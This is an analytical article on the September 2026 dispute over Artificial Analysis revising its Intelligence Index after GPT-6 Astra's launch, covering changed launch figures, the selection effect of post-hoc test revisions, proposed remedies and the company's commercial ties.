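Neither result compares Astra with Fable 5.1, which had no published score. The nearest comparison is with Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in the standard harness. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, later reported that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's own harness. The company was testing its own product, but the result suggests that Astra is not the only model that can score near 100% in a helpful harness.

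ARC Prize's figures were available before Artificial Analysis changed its index. On 3 September the programmer Simon Willison quoted both scores and the Artificial Analysis result in a blog post about Astra.

### User votes on Arena

Arena ranks models mainly by its users' votes, which they cast after comparing answers from two models without knowing which is which. Its rankings could not have influenced the first revision of the Intelligence Index, because they did not yet include Astra. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Astra entered the web development ranking on 5 September, the agent ranking on 8 September and the main text ranking on 11 September. Fable 5.1 had been in the text and web development rankings since 2 September. When Astra and Fable 5.1 tied in the Intelligence Index on 7 September, web development was therefore the only one of these three rankings to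 include both.

Even an earlier text rating might not have shown which of two closely matched models was better. Arena lists Claude Fable 5 at 1506 points and Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, at 1505, a gap so small that users would prefer each model's answers about half the time. But Epoch's index puts the same two models 7.5 points apart. People who compare short answers may not notice differences that matter in long or difficult tasks, though their votes capture qualities, such as clear writing, that most automated tests ignore.

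Arena instead bases its agent ranking on what happens while people work with an agent, such as whether they download the files it makes or express disapproval.

### OpenAI's launch figures

Astra beats Sol on all 33 capability measures for which OpenAI's tables give results for both. Some leads are tiny, such as 60.3% to 59.9% on LifeSciBench, a biology test, while others are large, such as 64.6% to 22.4% on Terminal-Bench Science. Among the 16 measures that include Fable 5.1, Astra loses only on the Intelligence Index and on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where Fable leads by 65.0% to 57.2%.

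OpenAI chose the tests and ran many of them itself, so these counts are weaker evidence than they seem. The tables also show each model's best result at any effort level, and the set-up sometimes differed between models. On the coding test FrontierCode, for example, Astra received extra instructions to avoid unnecessary files and follow the conventions of the existing code. It led Fable 5.1 by only 0.9 and 2.4 percentage points on the two versions of that test.

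Some figures can be checked against those of Artificial Analysis:

| Test | Source | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, completed in full | Launch announcement | 41.4% | 31.4% | 18.1% |
| | Artificial Analysis | 41.6% | 32.1% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Launch announcement | 57.9% | 55.8% | 37.3% |
| | Artificial Analysis | 59.1% | 52.0% | 39.9% |
| DeepSWE | Launch announcement | 74.1% | 67.4% | 72.7% |
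| | Artificial Analysis | 68% | – | 72% |

The first two tests were the ones Artificial Analysis added to its index four days after the launch. The two sources rank the models in the same order on both, although Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench is much smaller in OpenAI's figures. On DeepSWE, they disagree on whether Astra or Sol is better.

### Changes after publication

OpenAI changed some of its figures after the announcement first appeared. Forlini (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. OpenAI published the page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon with different numbers. Some of them had changed again by the following evening. The last column shows figures from a later copy of the page.

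| Result | First version | Changes by 4 September | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination test (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4%, then 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5%, then 83% | 83.0% |
| Sol, recent software vulnerabilities | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
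| Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score had already changed before publication, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9%. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% as Astra's score at max effort and 99.9% as its score at high effort, which would explain the change.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that the changes were fixes meant to give the best estimate of each model's performance. This explanation is plausible for many of the changes, but Fable 5.1's temporary drop on FrontierMath was almost ten points, or about four of the 41 problems. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, suspected that companies rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for marketing. They also criticized OpenAI for explaining too little about its hallucination test, including how many questions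 it has.

Some changes reduced Astra's lead, including Sol's temporary gain on the vulnerability test and Fable 5.1's lasting gain on HealthBench. Zeeb recorded an early version in which Astra led Sol by 37.8% to 28.7% on GeneBench Pro, a genetics test. In the later copy, Astra leads by 37.1% to 32.3%. None of the recorded changes altered which model was ahead. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late corrections are common around a launch, but that companies should explain what they changed in the test when they revise a score.

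## The dispute over the timing of the revisions

On 3 September, Artificial Analysis published a result that put Astra level with its predecessor, and the next day it changed the index. Some developers who discussed the change online preferred the new ranking but distrusted how the company had arrived at it. One thought the old index was clearly bad but that changing it like this was unscientific.

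### The company's reasons

In its announcement of version 4.2, Artificial Analysis said it was giving an early release to parts of version 5, which it had been working on for months. It noted that eight months had passed since version 4 appeared in January. The company said it had held back updates during recent launches, but now considered an immediate one important because the leading models were advancing so quickly. It also said that more small releases would follow soon.

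Artificial Analysis released the next revision three days later and again described the changes as a subset of those planned for version 5. This time it also defended them, writing that each change in the two versions "stands on its own merits" and that the changes made the index more realistic, harder to game and less saturated.

These reasons explain why the company wanted new tests, but not why it introduced them that week. Wanting stability during launches is a reason to update before a launch or well after it, but 4 September was three days after Fable 5.1's launch and one day after Astra's. One developer said the revision would have looked better before both launches, but conceded that models now appear so often that no date is ideal. Artificial Analysis could have added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf in early August, when both were already available and it released version 4.1.1, but it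 used that version mainly to change the grading.

### The selection effect

Critics point to the launch-day result, which contradicted users' first impressions and most other tests. Some developers concluded that Artificial Analysis had rushed out a new version of the index because the old one made the company look bad.

They had no direct evidence of the company's motives, but their objection doesn't depend on them. An evaluator who sees a surprising score has a reason to look for faults in the tests, and any large set of tests has some. Faults behind scores that match expectations are more likely to stay, because the evaluator has no such reason to look for them. An index revised only after surprises will therefore drift toward what people already believe, even if every revision is an improvement. It then loses much of its value, because readers want an independent index for the cases in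 which common opinion is wrong.

In this invented example, an evaluator compares each new model with its predecessor, and everyone expects the new model to win. The evaluator has two fair sets of tests. If the new model is better, each set shows it ahead 80% of the time. If the two models are equally good, each set shows the new one ahead 50% of the time, by chance. The table gives the share of cases in which the evaluator reports that the new model is ahead.

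| Evaluator's rule | New model is better | Models are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Always use set A | 80% | 50% |
| Use set A, but switch to set B if the new model is not ahead | 96% | 75% |
| Always switch to set B | 80% | 50% |

When the models are equally good, set A shows the new one ahead in half of the cases, and set B does so in half of the rest, so the evaluator announces progress 75% of the time even though there is none and neither set is biased. The announcement is also weaker evidence. A reader who starts out thinking that the new model has a 50% chance of being better should raise this to 62% if the evaluator always uses set A, but only to 56% if it switches after disappointing results. The harm comes from deciding whether to change the tests based on the result, since changing them does no harm by itself, as the last row shows.

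The September revisions differ from the example in two ways. Older tests still made up 75% of version 4.2, so the new result was not independent of the old one, which weakens the effect. But Artificial Analysis also set new weights when it already knew Astra's scores on the older tests, and an evaluator in that position can choose among many possible rankings instead of two.

One developer defended the company by saying that scientists do this all the time, because an odd result often reveals a flaw in an experiment. This is true, and it would be strange to ignore an implausible result. But the defense answers the critics only if plausible results get the same scrutiny. The dispute therefore depends on whether Artificial Analysis would have released version 4.2 that week if Astra had entered the index in first place, which the public record does not establish.

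### Tests that existed before the launch

All four tests that Artificial Analysis added in September existed before Astra's launch or were in use by that day, so the company did not invent them in response to Astra's score.

| Test | Earliest record | Weight in version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP.pdf | Released in April 2026 | 10% |
| AutomationBench | Paper from April, Artificial Analysis's own results by July | 5% |
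| AA-Briefcase | Introduced on 18 June | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | In OpenAI's results on 3 September | 10% |

Version 4.2 would also have been hard to prepare in a day. It required 500 attempts per model on GDP.pdf, a review of AA-LCR's answer keys and new Elo ratings for two tests. This supports the claim that the work had been under way for some time, but the decision to release version 4.2 could still have depended on Astra's score. Artificial Analysis published results for six settings of Astra on launch day, so it had probably received the model earlier.

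The new weights are harder to defend on timing, because the company announced them only after it had published Astra's launch-day score. Astra's four-point lead over Sol in version 4.2 came mostly from changes to the older part of the index. Raising the weight of AA-Omniscience's non-hallucination component from 4% to 5% added about 0.4 points to that lead, since Astra scored 41 percentage points higher than Sol on it.

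Critics could also point to the five tests that OpenAI chose to chart at the top of its launch page. Two of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench, were added to the Intelligence Index four days after the launch, and a third, Terminal-Bench-Science, was added in October. Artificial Analysis could have known from this page that the first two would favor Astra.

A more ordinary explanation for the overlap is that both companies needed tests that the best models had not yet mastered, and Artificial Analysis had been running its own version of AutomationBench since the summer. The company also had easier ways to move Astra up if that was all it wanted. It left out the other two tests in OpenAI's charts, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, although at least one developer asked why ARC-AGI-3 was missing. Astra led Sol by about 55 percentage points on ARC-AGI-3 in its standard harness, so a weight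 of just 5% would have added 2.7 points to Astra's lead. The new test with the largest weight, AA-Briefcase, favored Fable 5.1 over Astra.

### Effects on other models

Scores fell for every leading model with a published result under both versions, but they fell much less for Astra.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
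| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | −12 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 48 | −14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |

Astra rose in the ranking of these six models. The other five lost 12 to 14 points each and stayed in the same order, except that the new version broke one tie. The revisions did not favor OpenAI's models in general, since Sol lost as many points as any model in the table.

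This looks suspicious, but a justified correction would look the same. The old index gave 34% of its weight to GDPval-AA and the banking test, on which Astra did worse than Sol. If those weights underrated Astra in particular, correcting them would raise its score more than other models' scores. The new order of Astra and Sol also agrees with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Astra leads, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

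However, agreement with other rankings cannot settle the dispute, because an index that moves toward common opinion will also agree with them. As a small example, one developer had cited Muse Spark 1.3's high place in the old ranking as a sign that the index was unreliable, and the revisions moved the model from level with Fable 5 to two points behind it.

### The index as a time series

A separate objection is that an index with three versions in one week cannot show how AI is progressing. Version 4.2 lasted three days. Artificial Analysis's version history lists two further updates in September, versions 4.3.1 and 4.3.2, and a total of nine versions for 2026. The history gives exact dates for most of 2025 but only months for 2026, so it doesn't show that version 4.2 came out the day after Astra.

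The highest scores show the effect of reading the index as a time series. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports the January figure.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 51 |
| 1 September | 4.1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 |
| 7 September | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
| 27 October | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |

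Under version 4.0 alone, the top score rose from 51 to at least 61 by the end of May. Yet a direct comparison of the top scores in January and on 7 September, with no adjustment for version changes, shows a gain of only two points.

Recalculating old models' scores under each new version keeps the current ranking consistent, but it does not correct scores that people have already quoted, and models that their developers have withdrawn cannot be run on new tests. The objection therefore applies to long-term comparisons, not to which current model is best.

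### Proposed remedies

One developer proposed that Artificial Analysis commit to a fixed schedule of updates. Surprising scores would then no longer determine when the index is revised, as in the last row of the invented example. But an evaluator that updates every three months can still adjust the weights to the latest results if it sets them on the last day. A schedule works best if the evaluator also publishes the new tests and weights before it runs the next major model. However, a saturated or faulty test may then stay in the index for weeks after the problem is widely known.

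The same developer suggested a looser rule, under which the company would commit in advance to re-examining its tests after every result, surprising or not. The company could then repair faults at once, but it would have to do more work, most of it on results that nobody disputes.

Publishing the old and new versions side by side would be simpler. At least one reader asked in September how to see the previous ranking. Artificial Analysis already had version 4.1.1 scores for the leading models, so it could have left that table online at almost no cost. Adding new models would cost more, but running the old index on Astra at max effort had cost only $3,013. With both rankings, readers could have seen that Astra's position depended on the version. The company still runs some tests that it has removed from the index, including IFBench and GDPval-AA, but separate test results do not give readers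 the old total.

Artificial Analysis used a similar remedy for an article later in September. The article, about a new cybersecurity index, carries a notice that it is the original text with the results as of launch, and the notice links to a leaderboard for current figures. For Astra, Artificial Analysis replaced the launch-day text with one about the tie. Keeping the original text with a similar notice would have preserved Astra's launch-day result.

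Another approach is to keep scores comparable when the tests change. In *the ai progress number that always*, the blogger datamager did this with a method from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose questions change every year. The resulting index has no upper limit, and the best models gained nearly 1,900 points on it in three and a half years. This method would have prevented the apparent drop from 66 to 53, but it would not have removed the selection effect, because someone still has to choose the tests.

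### Commercial relations

Artificial Analysis does business with the industry it ranks. According to Summify's summary of an interview with the company's founders, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, it provides public data on models and private benchmarking for companies building AI. That description could cover both model developers and companies that build products with their models.

Some of its investors are publicly known too. Latent.Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), the introduction to a podcast with the founders, reports that Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross funded a full seed round through their AI Grant program. It also says that every major laboratory trusts the company's benchmarks. The DeepLearning.AI article discloses that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, invested in the company.

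Some of Artificial Analysis's partners have models in its rankings. On 25 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced an alliance for testing AI in cyber defense, with Nvidia, IBM, Vercel and Collinear AI as its first partners. Its cybersecurity index combines three partner-contributed and open tests. In October, Artificial Analysis ranked one of Nvidia's language models as the leading American model with open weights.

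The firms that supply tests also have ties to model developers. Cognition, whose private coding test Artificial Analysis added to the index in October, makes the programming agent Devin. OpenAI's launch page includes a customer statement praising Astra's performance in Devin. On Cognition's test, however, Claude Opus 5.5 beat Astra by 46% to 42%.

Artificial Analysis has a possible conflict of interest because it ranks its potential customers, and a public list of its laboratory clients would help readers judge how serious the conflict is. These relationships are not evidence that a customer, partner or investor influenced the September revisions. The company also published Astra's weak launch-day result, when it could have waited a day and published only the better one.

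### Version 5 as a later check

Artificial Analysis released version 5 on 27 October, 53 days after version 4.2, and kept all four new tests from September. Version 5 gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Keeping the tests is some evidence that the company did not improvise the September changes to repair one ranking, because it might otherwise have dropped them once it had time to finish version 5.

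| Origin | Tests and weights in version 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Added in September | AA-Briefcase 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% | 35% |
| In the index on 3 September, since revised | AA-Omniscience v1.1 15%, HLE-Diamond 10%, CritPt v2 10% | 35% |
| Added in October | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench-Science 15% | 30% |

This supports the company's statement that it had taken the September tests from its plans for version 5. It also shows how fast the index was changing, since none of the tests in use when Astra launched remained in the same form eight weeks later.

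Two of the September decisions did not last. Version 4.2 raised SciCode's weight from 8% to 10%, but version 5 removed the test. GDP.pdf entered at 10% and later dropped to 5%. Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on SciCode and lower on GDP.pdf, so the two reversals favored different models. They suggest that the company had not fully settled the weights when it released the interim versions.

Artificial Analysis had promised more private tests, and their share of the index rose from 45% to 60%. Half of that share comes from the company's own tests, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, and the rest from AutomationBench-AA, CritPt and FrontierCode 2.0. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 coding tasks from real open-source projects, and models are graded on whether a project's maintainers would accept their changes.

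Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58 points, followed by Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Fable 5.1 was outside the top three, so it scored at most 55. Astra, which had tied with Fable in September, now led it by about two points or more and was still cheaper, at $6.24 per task against Fable's $13.04.

This time, some scores rose and others fell. Astra gained four points compared with version 4.3, while the open-weights model GLM-5.3 fell from 44 to 32, widening the gap between them from nine points to 25. Astra also led the new science test, Terminal-Bench-Science, with 63%, while most open-weights models scored below 10%.

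Three revisions in a row had now moved Astra up relative to Fable 5.1, from five points behind to level and then ahead. A critic could point to this pattern, but it adds little evidence if the company planned the revisions together as version 5, because they would then be one decision released in three parts. Version 5 is also a limited check, because the same company designed it after the dispute and kept tests that had favored Astra in September.

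The results on those tests are more informative. In September, Astra led three of the four new tests. By the time version 5 came out, OpenAI led none of them:

- Claude Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase.
- Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0.
- Gemini 4 Argon led AutomationBench-AA.
- Muse Wonder Full led GDP.pdf.

Tests that only suited OpenAI's models would not have produced this result.

The day after the release, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) argued in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers are much better at raising scores than evaluators are at building meaningful tests for the strongest models. The difficulty of building such tests helps explain frequent revisions, but it also leaves outsiders with few comparable rankings to check the revisions against.

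Artificial Analysis corrected the new version in November. Version 5.0.1 changed the grading of CritPt, and the company regraded every model on it. By 17 November, it listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 instead of 58, probably because of the regrading, while Astra stayed at 57.

### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index together with version 5. It is meant to track models over time on one continuous scale. According to the company's *AI Trends*, the index estimates general capability from Artificial Analysis's tests using item response theory, the family of methods behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

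Such a method can connect old and new tests through models that took both. Suppose an older model solves 80% of an easy test and 50% of a hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1 in Epoch AI's formula, the hard test is about 14 points more difficult. A new model that takes only the hard test and solves 60% of it then scores about four points above the older model. Its percentage is lower than the older model's 80% on the easy test, but the scale adjusts for difficulty.

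With a scale of this kind, Artificial Analysis can replace a saturated test without making every model appear to get worse. But the link between the old and new tests depends on how many models have results on both, and estimates for older models can shift when new results come in. The company also still chooses the tests, so even on a continuous scale, that choice can raise or lower the score of a model with uneven abilities, such as Astra, which is strong in mathematics and weaker in software engineering.
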